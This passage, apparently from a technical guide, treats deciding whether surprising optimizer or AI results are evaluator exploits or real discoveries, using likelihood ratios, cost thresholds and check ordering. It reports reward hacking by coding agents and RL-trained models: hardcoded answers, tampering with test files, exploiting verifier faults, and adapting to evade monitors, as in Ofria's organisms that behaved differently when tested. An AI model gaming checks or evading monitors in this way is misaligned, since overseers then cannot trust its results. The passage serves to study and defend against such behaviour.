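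Hodjat's multiplexer also looked too simple, but it was correct. Good solutions are often simple, so simplicity alone is weak evidence of an exploit. The evidence is strong when a result ignores information that every real solution needs, however often breakthroughs occur.

The way a high score spreads can also help distinguish an exploit from a real improvement. In one GenProg experiment, the scoring code compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores. One program had deleted the answer files, and without them the scoring code gave every program a perfect score. A real improvement usually starts in one candidate and spreads as the search copies it. When unrelated candidates all improve at once, a fault in the evaluator is more likely.

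The CloudCast program that looked for the scoring functions is a similar case, since a program that plans data transfers has no legitimate need for them. Searching the code for such behaviour would probably separate exploits from breakthroughs better than limiting the score.

### How accurate automatic detectors are

Reading every candidate takes time, so teams use software to look for signs of exploits. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) measured how well three kinds of detector work. They gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems, with a script and a file of tests that the agents could read and edit. The detectors were tests that the agents never saw, a check for changes to the test files, and language models that judged the finished program.

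The file check was the least useful for finding bad programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model to delete or modify the test files. It did so in six submissions, and all six programs were correct. In most of these cases it deleted the test script after passing the tests, apparently because it had been trained to clean up. Tampering with the tests was therefore no evidence here that a program was wrong, though it may be a good reason to distrust an agent.

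Nine of the problems had faulty or overly strict tests. Going by the published percentages, 8 of the programs that passed every visible test on the other 145 problems relied on stored answers or on shortcuts that don't solve the problem in general. The held-out tests caught 5 of these 8. They also rejected 4 of the 268 other programs that passed the visible tests. Those 4 were real attempts to solve the problem, but they ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Gabor and colleagues count them as false alarms, though a team that wants working code would be right to reject them.

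The 3 programs that escaped detection were all shortcuts written by Claude Sonnet 4. The held-out tests came from the same collection as the visible ones, so they had the same gaps.

The judges saw the problem and the finished program but not the tests. When shortcuts were not counted as exploits, GPT-5 had a false-alarm rate of about 1% and missed 16.7% of exploits. All of its misses and most of its false alarms involved the nine problems with bad tests, where what counts as an exploit is often debatable. Older models varied more, and GPT-3.5 Turbo missed about half of the exploits.

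METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, also used GPT-5 as a judge, on longer and more complex tasks. Gabor and colleagues report that the judge had the same miss rate on those tasks but a false-alarm rate of 4.6%. The table gives the likelihood ratios for each pair of error rates.

| Detector | False alarms | Misses | Ratio if it flags a result | Ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
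| Held-out tests | 1.5% | 38% | 42 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 as judge, contest problems | 1.0% | 16.7% | 82 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5 as judge, METR's tasks | 4.6% | 16.7% | 18 | 0.17 |

The false-alarm rate matters a lot when exploits are rare. METR found exploits in 18 of 789 runs, or 2.3%. At that base rate, a flag with a ratio of 18 raises *p* to 0.30. Someone who borrowed the ratio of 82 from the contest problems would put *p* at 0.66. Judges may do worse still on large software projects. According to Gabor and colleagues, ImpossibleBench, another benchmark of coding agents, found that judges performed substantially worse on changes to real projects than on contest problems.

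These figures come from only 8 exploits for the held-out tests and about a dozen for the judge on the contest problems. The EvilGenie miss rates are also minimums, because the researchers reviewed the flagged programs but only spot-checked the rest. Gabor and colleagues calculated the judge's rates over all submissions, including many that failed the visible tests. A team that examines only high scorers should measure its detector on high scorers, because its error rates may differ there.

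### Signs that share a cause

Krčah's best scorers were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times better than before. Counting height and score as separate evidence would overstate the evidence that they were exploits, because the long pole produced the high score.

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the signs are independent within each group. Among exploits, knowing that a result shows one sign must not change the chance that it shows the other, and the same must hold among discoveries. Otherwise the second ratio has to take the first sign into account:

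combined ratio = ratio of the first sign × ratio of the second sign among results that show the first.

Suppose a team has audited 100 exploits and 100 discoveries. An early peak occurs in 40 of the exploits and 20 of the discoveries, and odd-looking code occurs at the same rates. Each sign has a ratio of 2, so multiplying them gives 4. But the two signs occur together in 32 of the exploits and 16 of the discoveries, so their combined ratio is still 2. In the running example with π = 0.1, the team needs a ratio of 2.25 to reject a result, so multiplying would lead it to reject results with both signs when it should accept them.

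Clean verdicts from several judges can mislead in the same way. Many of the judges in EvilGenie missed exploits on the same problem, which had an incorrect test. The judges couldn't see the tests, so a program written to match the wrong answer could look like an honest mistake. Suppose that 70% of surprising results are exploits, and two judges with GPT-5's error rates on the contest problems both clear one. Multiplying their ratios lowers *p* to 0.06, so a team with a threshold of 0.2 would accept the result. But if the second judge misses exactly the exploits that the first one misses, its verdict adds no information, so *p* is 0.28 and the team should reject the result.

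Two signs together can also be stronger evidence than the product of their separate ratios. Honest programs often pass the visible tests, and honest but wrong programs often fail the held-out ones, so neither result alone is much evidence of an exploit. The combination of passing the visible tests and failing the held-out ones has a ratio of 42 in the table.

A team with enough audits can count how often each combination of signs occurs. If it has only a few, it is safer to group signs that probably share a cause and use only the most informative one from each group. Detectors that examine different things, such as the program's code and its behaviour on new inputs, are more likely to make independent errors than two language models reading the same code.

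### Signs that stop working

All these ratios assume that the search has not adapted to the detector. Charles Ofria saw this kind of adaptation while studying evolution in digital organisms. According to Lehman and colleagues, he wanted to study robustness to mutations without letting the organisms replicate any faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

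Replication rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and replicated faster everywhere else.

He then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but replication rates still rose. Certain tasks sped up replication, and some organisms now performed them only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and its descendants could still replicate faster afterwards.

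The same process can ruin a good detector. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of exploits and 5% of discoveries. A flag then has a ratio of 16, and a clean verdict has a ratio of 0.21. If the search discards every flagged candidate and tries ten variants of an exploit, each with an independent 80% chance of being flagged, there is an 89% chance that at least one gets through. The search then produces more variants like the ones that passed, and the monitor catches a smaller share of them. Once it flags only 10% of exploits, and still 5% of discoveries, a flag has a ratio of 2 and a clean verdict has a ratio of 0.95, which is almost no evidence. A team that still used 0.21 for a clean verdict would accept too many exploits.

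Sakarvadia and colleagues avoided this problem by applying their limit after the search. If they had built it into the scoring, the search might well have favoured exploits that scored 0.0149. EvilGenie's held-out tests were similarly informative because the agents did not know about them and got no feedback from them. If a team repeatedly uses held-out tests to choose which candidates to develop, those tests become part of the evaluator, and the team needs new ones to judge the winner.

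Ofria eventually stopped relying on a separate test. He instead tracked replication rates along each line of descent and removed any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. Organisms could then no longer pass by behaving differently in a test environment.

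## Putting a cost on each error

The threshold *R*/(*R* + *D*) depends on the loss from rejecting a discovery and the loss from deploying an exploit. The running example assumed these were 50 and 200 units, but a real team has to estimate them. Each loss has several parts, and its size depends on what happens to the result after the decision.

### What a rejected discovery costs

In early 2016, the quantum physicist Mario Krenn sat in a café in Vienna with printouts from MELVIN, a program he had written to design experiments with light. MELVIN randomly combined lasers, crystals, beam splitters and other standard parts, then calculated what each arrangement would produce. When an arrangement proved useful, the program added it to its toolbox for later designs.

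Krenn wanted arrangements that produce entangled photons, which share a single quantum state even when far apart. He had given MELVIN two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions. He expected combined states of at most nine dimensions, but one solution had much higher entanglement than the rest. In Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived*, he recalls thinking, "My program has a bug because the solution cannot exist."

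Krenn kept the solution and worked out why it was possible. MELVIN had put the two crystals inside an interferometer, a device that splits a photon's path and recombines the parts. There, the two crystals were equivalent to a larger number of crystals whose photons travel overlapping paths, so that detecting a photon does not reveal which crystal it came from. Physicists had devised simpler experiments of this kind in 1991 and 1994.

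Krenn and his colleagues could then generalize the design. By 2021, a team led by Lan-Tian Feng at the University of Science and Technology of China had worked with Krenn to put a four-crystal version on a single chip and collect data from it for more than 16 hours. According to the University of Vienna's *Hidden bridge between quantum experiments and graph theory uncovered using Melvin* (2017), the researchers also noticed a sequence of numbers in the puzzling solution that they could find only in graph theory, the mathematics of networks. They found that graph theory can predict the results of quantum experiments, and that these experiments can answer questions in graph theory. Krenn's group later used graphs in a successor program, THESEUS, which is orders of magnitude faster than MELVIN. Physicists understand its designs almost immediately, whereas MELVIN's took them days or weeks.

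*R* therefore includes the direct use of the result, what people would have learned from it, any improvement to the optimizer, and the work that went into finding it. In the running example, direct use counted for 40, the work of finding the result for 10, and the other two for nothing. A team should also subtract the effort that the further work requires, since the chip and THESEUS took years of effort that could have gone elsewhere.

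MELVIN's solution is well known because so much came of it, so its value isn't typical. *R* is an average over all the discoveries a team might reject, based on how those discoveries look when the team decides. But a few very valuable discoveries can raise that average a lot. If one discovery in 100 is worth 5,000 units and the others are worth 50 each, the average is about 100, and the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.33.

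### Losing a discovery or delaying it

Aephraim Steinberg, a physicist who did not work on MELVIN, told Scientific American that, as far as he knew, nobody had thought of the generalized experiment in the intervening decades, and that people might never have done so. If he is right, deleting the solution might have lost it for good. Other discoveries are easy to find again. GPT-6 Astra solved Erdős problem 74 in every attempt, so a team that threw away one of its proofs could have run the model again to get another.

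If *L* is the loss when a discovery disappears for good, *q* is the probability that the team gets it back, and *k* is the share of its value that survives the delay, then

*R* = *L*(1 − *qk*).

Suppose that the team in the running example archives its rejected results, has an 80% chance of recovering any discovery among them, and loses nothing by waiting. *R* falls from 50 to 10, and the threshold falls from 0.2 to about 0.05. If the delay reduces a discovery's value by a quarter, for instance because a competitor publishes first, *R* is 20 and the threshold is about 0.09. Archiving really does reduce *R*, whereas in an earlier example the team arrived at 10 because its records left out the benefits it had forgone.

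Teams can easily overestimate *q*. If the search finds the same discovery again and the team applies the same rule to the same evidence, the team will reject it again. Recurrence doesn't distinguish a discovery from an exploit, because exploits recur too. The team needs something new, such as a repaired evaluator, a better check or a person with time to read the code. The archive should contain the candidate itself, the version of the evaluator and the reason for the rejection, and someone should be responsible for reopening rejected candidates. If nobody reopens them, *q* is zero and *R* is still 50.

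Rejecting a candidate during a search usually does less harm than rejecting a finished result, because the search can produce similar candidates. But MELVIN built new arrangements out of old ones, so discarding a useful arrangement would also have lost the designs that depended on it.

### Exploits inside a search

*D* depends on how far an exploit gets before someone stops it. During a search, an accepted candidate influences what the optimizer tries next, so an exploit can do considerable damage to the search even if no one uses it outside the computer.

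The GenProg program that deleted the answer files is an extreme case, because the search could not use the perfect scores that followed to choose which programs to keep. If a run uses 100 units and this happens a third of the way through, the remaining 67 units are wasted. A team that saves the population and the files after every tenth of the run can limit the loss to about 10 units if it notices the problem promptly.

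Exploits can also spread when developers train language models with reinforcement learning. In a common method, the model writes several answers to each problem and an automatic verifier marks each one right or wrong. Training then makes answers like the successful ones more likely, including any that succeeded by exploiting a fault in the verifier.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted faults in a verifier to see how much harm each would do. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Each of the 500 training steps used 64 new problems, with four answers to each. Afterwards, they measured the model's true accuracy on 500 other problems, with 16 attempts at each. Before this training, the model got 20.6% right.

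| Fault in the verifier | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% |

The random faults did little harm, although they affected half of the wrong answers or half of the correct ones from the start. The "python" fault was disastrous because the model learned a way of answering along with the word. It wrote Python-like code that it could not run, then made up the output. With the "Certainly" fault, the model mostly put the word at the beginning and still did the arithmetic.

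When Egashira and colleagues made the same "python" fault work only half the time, the model did not exploit it, and training went almost as well as with a correct verifier. When the fault worked 80% of the time, the model's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about 100 steps. One likely reason the model didn't exploit the fault at 50% is that solving the problems earns more reward than the exploit once the model can solve more than half of them. But the untrained model solved only a fifth of them, so this doesn't explain why it didn't adopt the exploit early in training.

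In further runs with three-word phrases, the harm from such a fault depended on how often the model already used the phrase and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Accuracy usually collapsed when the phrase was common and answers containing it were worse. Rewarding "reason step by", which appeared in 12.8% of the initial answers, left the model repeating its instructions, with an accuracy of about 2%. When answers containing a common phrase were better than average, training stalled at a mediocre level. Rewarding a rarer phrase that went with worse answers did little harm, because the model stopped using it as its arithmetic improved.

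The harm a fault does therefore depends on the optimizer as well as the evaluator. A different model, already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the fault that ruined Qwen3-1.7B did not harm it.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and similarly concluded that the harm from an error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model can find and reproduce it. In one study they describe, stock opening phrases easily swayed the judge, and 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". The evidence is narrow, though, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

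Faults that occur naturally can be much less harmful than planted ones. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models on 250 programming tasks for 400 steps. One group of runs used the tasks' original tests, about three per task, which some wrong programs passed. The other used about 105 extra tests per task. In the main model, the original tests inflated the training score by 8.37 percentage points. On new tasks, the models trained with the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference. The models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program before training, and these did not become more common during it. Zhang makes no claim about longer training or larger models.

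False alarms usually do less damage in training. When Egashira and colleagues made the verifier reject every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and eventually did about as well. A low *R* and a potentially high *D* favor a strict verifier, but if it rejects every correct answer to one kind of problem, the model can't learn to solve that kind.

### Exploits in print and in use

An inflated score can mislead readers even when it does the model no harm. Anyone who published the 8.37 points in Zhang's experiment as an improvement in programming would be reporting an exploit.

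In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models rewrite code for graphics chips, and claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Outside programmers soon found that some of the code did not achieve these speed-ups. The company then acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the check for correct output in a number of cases.

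At publication, *D* includes the correction, the damage to the team's reputation and the time that other people waste. The wasted time can easily be the largest part. If 50 groups each spend 2 units trying to reproduce or build on a false result, they lose 100 units in total, none of which appears in the publishing team's accounts.

Once a result is in use, *D* depends mainly on how quickly the fault shows and whether anyone can undo the damage. If GPU code is merely slow, its users pay for extra computing time until they replace it, but if it returns wrong numbers, it can corrupt everything they calculate with it. The fault in Feldt's first brake controllers would have been obvious in use, but only after an aircraft had failed to stop.

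A later check reduces *D* at the earlier stages. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of exploits, at a loss of 5 units each, and the other 10% go into use, at a loss of 200 each. The average loss from accepting an exploit at the search stage is then 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 200 = 24.5, and with *R* at 50 the threshold there is 0.67. The search team can be this lenient as long as the reviewer does catch 90%. If the reviewer assumes the search team has already been careful and only glances at the results, *D* is still close to 200.

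### How the stage moves the threshold

A team can also reduce *D* by accepting a result provisionally. It might use a new cache rule on a few servers and keep the old one ready, or publish a proof clearly labeled as unchecked. If this lowers *D* from 200 to 20 in the running example, the threshold rises to 50/70, or about 0.71. The last two columns of the table give the expected loss from each action when *p* is 0.3.

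| Arrangement | *R* | *D* | Threshold | Loss if accepted | Loss if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 50 | 200 | 0.20 | 60 | 35 |
| Archive rejected results | 10 | 200 | 0.05 | 60 | 7 |
| Accept provisionally | 50 | 20 | 0.71 | 6 | 35 |
| Do both | 10 | 20 | 0.33 | 6 | 7 |

Given the same evidence, a team that archives its rejected results should reject this one, and a team that can accept it provisionally should accept it. Either arrangement reduces the loss from the better action from 35 to 7 or less, not counting the resources needed to run the arrangement. The suspicion score in the worked example only reduced it to about 20. A team arguing over the exact threshold may therefore gain more by reducing the harm its mistakes cause.

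Provisional use may bring fewer benefits than full use. If it gives the team only half of the 40 units that a discovery would otherwise bring, *R* is 20 + 10 = 30, and the threshold drops from 0.71 to 0.6.

### Asking people for the ratio

Few teams can put a figure on *R* or *D*, but the threshold needs only their ratio. The simplest way to get it is to ask: "How many lost discoveries would be as bad as one deployed exploit?" If the answer is *n*, then *D* = *nR* and the threshold is

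1/(1 + *n*).

An answer of 4 gives a threshold of 0.2, as in the running example, and an answer of 9 gives 0.1. The question should name a stage and describe a specific exploit and a typical discovery, because people given only the word "exploit" may imagine anything from a slow program to a crashed aircraft.

*Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) describes a precedent from medicine. In 1971, Lusted asked physicians to compare the value of correct tuberculosis diagnoses with the harm from errors, item by item. The items included the value to the patient and to society, but also the physician's fee, self-esteem and reputation with colleagues. By their answers, one missed case was as bad as 400 false alarms, which makes the threshold a probability of 1/401, or about 0.25%.

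Teams that do have figures should subtract what they would lose anyway. Kaivanto and Steel also report DeBaun and Sox's estimates for lead poisoning. A missed case cost $6,159, but a correctly diagnosed case still cost $4,361, so the error added $1,798. A false alarm cost $168 and a correct result for a healthy person cost $63, so that error added $105. The ratio of the added costs was about 17, compared with about 37 for the full costs. Similarly, an optimizer team should leave the computing bill for a finished search out of *D*, because rejecting the exploit would not get the money back.

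The question is also worth asking as a probability: "How likely would an exploit have to be before you would reject the result?" Someone who says one exploit is as bad as four lost discoveries but would reject only above 50% has given incompatible answers. The ratio is probably the better starting point, because the students who set their own warning thresholds in Botzer and colleagues' experiments responded poorly to changes in the penalties.

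Existing rules also imply a ratio, as the 5% cap on false alarms did in the running example. Kaivanto and Steel warn that the implied ratio is one that would justify the rule, and that the people who chose the rule may have had other reasons or none. Still, a team that sees the ratio may decide that it disagrees with its rule.

People will often give different answers, but the differences may not affect the decision. If the answers range from 2 to 10, the thresholds range from 0.33 to 0.09. Everyone should then reject a result with a *p* of 0.5 and accept one with a *p* of 0.05, so the team has to settle the disagreement only when *p* is between 0.09 and 0.33.

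### Who should set the costs

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists should weigh the consequences of error. They call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argues that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. Since evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, the scientist has to decide when it is strong enough. That depends on how serious a mistake would be, which is an ethical question. For example, we would want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Heather Douglas has since extended the argument. As Kaivanto and Steel summarize it, she holds that scientists have a moral responsibility to consider the harm their errors might do,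 even in choices they make while producing the evidence, such as whether to record a tumour as malignant. A reviewer labelling a borderline result, such as the thick lens, makes a similar choice, which changes π before anyone sets a threshold.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replies that scientists should report probabilities and let others decide. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. The same probability that the batch is safe might justify giving it to pet monkeys but not to children. A single decision to accept or reject the batch therefore can't suit both uses, and applying the stricter standard to both would be wrong for the monkeys.

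The same applies to optimizer results. Suppose some code has a *p* of 0.1 and *R* is 50 for everyone. A hobbyist who would lose 20 if the code turned out to be an exploit has a threshold of 0.71 and should use it. A hospital that would lose 2,000 has a threshold of about 0.02 and should not. Both can decide correctly if they are given the probability, but a single label of "accepted" or "rejected" would mislead one of them.

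Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct, and that accepting this hypothesis also requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answers that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considers the objection a serious difficulty for his view. He also concedes that his view looks nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws, without probabilities attached.

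Rudner's point has some force here, because a reported *p* depends on judgements about which past results to count and which signs are independent. A team can publish those judgements with the number, so that users who disagree can recalculate it. But some users need a recommendation. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends a version of Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, arguing that, for pragmatic reasons, they cannot avoid value judgements.

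Jeffrey's division of labour works least well inside a search. The software has to keep or discard thousands of candidates without human input, so whoever writes it must choose a threshold in advance. The team bears the consequences of most mistakes at this stage, so it can reasonably set the costs itself. After publication, other people bear much of *D* while the team gets much of the credit for a discovery, so a team that sets the costs alone has an incentive to make *D* too small.

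Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, object to letting social values into scientific inference at all. They argue that evidence cannot settle disagreements about such values, so including them would make it harder for scientists to reach a consensus. They also want to separate whether evidence is scientifically sufficient from whether to act on it. An optimizer team can adopt this separation without accepting the whole argument, by estimating *p* before it discusses costs. Otherwise, a reviewer who fears deploying an exploit may raise *p* from 0.15 to 0.3 and reject the result, although the threshold of 0.2 already treats accepting an exploit as four times as costly as rejecting a discovery.

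Kaivanto and Steel use signal detection theory to work out what follows if values belong in science, without trying to settle whether they do. Their main complaint is that the debate has largely ignored base rates. With Lusted's ratio of 400 and a test whose *d*′ is 1, the best rule would give about 2% of healthy people a false alarm in the United States, where they put the prevalence of tuberculosis at 0.05%. In Lusaka province in Zambia, where it was 0.87%, the same ratio and test would give 78% of healthy people a false alarm. So even if misses are ten times as bad as false alarms, we can't tell whether a rule is too strict or too lenient without a base rate.

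Ignoring base rates can also imply a value judgement that nobody intended. Tuberculosis is up to 17 times as common in American prisons as in the general population. Kaivanto and Steel point out that testing prisoners by the same standard of evidence as everyone else can be read as valuing their lives less. Similarly, if exploits are much more common among surprising results on hard tasks than on easy ones, a team that uses the same cut-off for both is in effect treating an exploit on a hard task as less serious.

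## Deciding when to check before accepting or rejecting

The thresholds calculated so far apply when a team must accept or reject a result on the evidence it already has. If the team can also spend resources on verifying the result first, the suspicion threshold becomes a pair of probabilities.

### Two thresholds instead of one

Suppose that a check costs *V* and is always right. A team that runs it will accept every discovery and reject every exploit, so its only loss is *V*. Without the check, accepting costs *pD* on average and rejecting costs (1 − *p*)*R*. The check therefore pays when

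*V* < *pD* and *V* < (1 − *p*)*R*,

or in other words when *p* lies between *V*/*D* and 1 − *V*/*R*.

In the running example, *R* is 50 and *D* is 200. If a check costs 5, the team should run it whenever *p* is between 0.025 and 0.90. Below 0.025, an exploit is so unlikely that the team should accept the result unchecked. Above 0.90, the team should reject the result unchecked, because a discovery is too unlikely to justify the check.

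The check is most useful when *p* is 0.2, the old threshold, because accepting and rejecting both have an expected loss of 40 there, which is *RD*/(*R* + *D*). If running the check itself involves a loss of 40 or more, it is not worth running at any value of *p*.

The rule for when to check comes from medicine. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the "testing" threshold, treat without a test above the "test-treatment" threshold, and test only between them. For a surprising optimizer result, the disease is an exploit, the test is a check for one, and the treatment is rejecting the result.

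Checks are less valuable when mistakes do less harm. In an earlier example, a team that archives its rejected results and accepts others provisionally had an *R* of 10 and a *D* of 20. For that team, even a perfect check is worth at most 6.7 units. If the check uses 5 units, it is worth running only when *p* is between 0.25 and 0.5, and at *p* = 0.3 it saves just 1 unit compared with accepting the result.

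### When the check can be wrong

Most checks make errors. Let *h* be the share of exploits that a check catches and *a* the share of discoveries that it passes. A team that runs the check and follows its verdict has an expected loss of

*V* + *p*(1 − *h*)*D* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)*R*.

The second term is the loss from exploits that pass, and the third is the loss from discoveries that fail. Setting the total equal to the loss from accepting, and then to the loss from rejecting, gives the two thresholds:

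lower = (*V* + (1 − *a*)*R*) / (*hD* + (1 − *a*)*R*)

upper = (*aR* − *V*) / (*aR* + (1 − *h*)*D*).

Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give the same formulas in medical terms and credit them to Pauker and Kassirer.

Suppose the 5-unit check catches 90% of exploits and passes 95% of discoveries. The range of *p* in which the check is worth running narrows from 0.025–0.90 to about 0.04–0.63. At *p* = 0.3, the expected loss from checking is 5 + 6 + 1.75 = 12.75, compared with 35 for rejecting the result and 60 for accepting it.

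Even if this check took no time or effort, it would be useless when *p* is below about 0.014 or above about 0.70. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) explain in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* that a test result outside such limits is too weak to change the decision. If *p* is 0.8 and the result passes, *p* falls only to about 0.30, which is still above 0.2, so the team should reject the result whatever the check finds.

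Teams can get the range wrong if they count errors without considering how harmful each one is. Böttcher and Felder describe guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology that recommend testing for stable coronary artery disease when its probability is between 15% and 85%. The society reasoned that the tests are right about 85% of the time, so outside this range doctors make fewer mistakes without them. That reasoning leaves out the cost of the test and treats both errors as equally harmful. A team that applied it to the check above would run the check for any *p* between 0.05 and 0.90. At 0.8, following the verdict would lead to an average loss of 21.5, compared with 10 for rejecting the result outright.

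Both thresholds fall when an exploit would do more harm. De Rooij and colleagues report a study in which doctors decided what to do about hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. For a stable hospital patient, the doctors' choices implied testing when the probability of tuberculosis was between about 8% and 97%. For an unstable one, the range was about 0.08% to 23%, because a delay in treatment could be fatal.

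If deploying an exploit costs 2,000 instead of 200, the upper limit for checking falls, and the 5-unit check is worth running only when *p* is between about 0.004 and 0.17. At *p* = 0.3, checking costs about 67 on average because the check misses one exploit in ten, while rejecting the result still costs 35. The team needs a more accurate check before it can consider accepting such a result.

A team can also use its existing evidence to decide which results to check. With the suspicion score from the worked example and π = 0.3, it would accept the least suspicious results, reject the most suspicious and check the remaining 68%. The average loss would be about 10.4, compared with 12.75 for checking everything and 20.2 for using the score alone. This assumes the check's errors don't depend on the score.

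### Putting several checks in order

Suppose the team also has a quick check that costs 1, catches 60% of exploits and passes 98% of discoveries. The team decides to accept a result only if it passes both checks. The order of the checks affects the cost, because a result that fails the first does not need the second. As Böttcher and Felder point out, the order does not affect the final verdict.

Running check 1 first costs *V*₁ plus *V*₂ times the probability that the result passes check 1. Comparing this with the cost of the opposite order shows that the team should start with the check that has the smaller value of

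price / probability that the result fails.

At *p* = 0.3, a result has a 19% chance of failing the quick check and a 31% chance of failing the 5-unit one. The quick check takes about 5 units per failure and the other takes about 16, so the quick check should go first. If the checks make independent errors, the total expected loss is 9.8, compared with 12.75 for the 5-unit check alone.

Requiring a result to pass every check can be worse than deciding after each check whether to run another. If *p* starts at 0.05, a pass on the quick check lowers it to about 0.02, which is below the 5-unit check's lower threshold, so the team should accept the result at once. A failure raises *p* to about 0.61, just inside the range where the 5-unit check is worth running, so the team should run it before rejecting the result. This policy has an expected loss of 5.9, compared with 9.4 for requiring both passes.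 The simplest method is to recalculate *p* after each check and compare it with the thresholds for the next one.

Doctors use cheap tests in the same way to avoid expensive ones. In Böttcher and Felder's colorectal cancer example, a stool test costs $19, a DNA test $649 and a colonoscopy $1,400. If 2% of people have the disease and doctors give colonoscopies only to those who test positive on both cheaper tests, 1.7% of people get one.

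Their calculations assume that the tests make independent errors, both among people with the disease and among those without it. Two checks of an optimizer's result often miss the same kinds of problems, and then the second check provides less evidence than these figures suggest.

### Spending a fixed budget

If a team has too many results to run every worthwhile check, it should compare how much each check is expected to save. Suppose it has six surprising results and 15 units of resources, enough for three checks that use 5 units each. The savings in the table are before subtracting those 5 units.

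| *p* | Better action without a check | Expected loss without a check | Saving from a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Accept | 10 | 6.6 |
| 0.10 | Accept | 20 | 15.8 |
| 0.20 | Either | 40 | 34.0 |
| 0.30 | Reject | 35 | 27.3 |
| 0.50 | Reject | 25 | 13.8 |
| 0.70 | Reject | 15 | 0.3 |

The team should check the results with a *p* of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.10, which saves 77 units in total. Checking the three most suspicious results would save only 41, because the team would have rejected them anyway, usually correctly.

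If checks take different amounts of resources, the team should rank them by savings per unit used. A 20-unit check of the result at 0.20 would save 1.7 per unit, while the 5-unit check of the result at 0.10 saves 3.2. Savings also grow with the stakes, so if *R* and *D* are both ten times as large for one result, checking it saves ten times as much.

Over a long period, a tight budget has the same effect as a higher price per check. If the budget covers only checks that save at least 15, the team should check when *p* is between about 0.10 and 0.48 instead of between 0.04 and 0.63.

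The table may understate the value of a check, because results from the same run may share an exploit and one check can then settle several of them. The ranking also never selects a result that looks safe, so the team should set aside part of the budget for random audits.

### What common checks leave open

The easiest check is usually a rule about what a valid output looks like. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, evolved programs that save memory while a language model handles a long text. The model stores data about every token, or piece of text, and each program selected which tokens to keep. One mutation removed the code that cut the list down to the permitted size, so the program kept every token and got an artificially high score.

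Poudel and colleagues responded by tightening the rule for outputs. A program that chooses tokens individually must now return exactly the permitted number of positions, with no duplicates and none outside the text. The evaluator treats any violation as invalid instead of giving it a low score, so a program cannot offset it with good results elsewhere. The number can vary slightly for programs that keep whole blocks of tokens, because an exact limit would have rejected legitimate designs. Checking such a rule takes very little computation and causes no false alarms if every real solution must obey it, but it doesn't show whether the program kept the right tokens.

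Testing every input, as Hodjat's team did with the multiplexer, leaves no untested input on which the result could fail. Most problems have too many inputs for this, so teams hold some tests back from the optimizer. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) compared two verifiers on 20 short programs, 16 of them wrong. One ran only the visible tests and also accepted programs that merely printed the expected text. It passed all 16 wrong programs. The other ran hidden tests and required the right return values. It rejected all 16 and passed the 4 correct programs.

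The wrong programs were of types known to pass weak tests, so these rates do not apply to ordinary code. Four correct programs are also too few to estimate the false alarm rate well. Even if the strict verifier rejected half of all correct programs, it would accept all four about 6% of the time. Hidden tests can have the same gaps as the visible ones, as they did in EvilGenie.

A second evaluator, written separately from the first, protects against faults in the first one's code. Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, spent $27.72 having Claude Fable 5.1 repeatedly rewrite a program that packs circles of different sizes into a square, to make the sum of their radii as large as possible. A checker that shared no code with the packing program confirmed, with no tolerance for rounding, that no circle overlapped another or crossed the edge, and it recalculated the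 sum of the radii. The results beat ten records on Packomania, a website that tracks the best known packings, by 2.4% to 5.4%, and the site accepted them.

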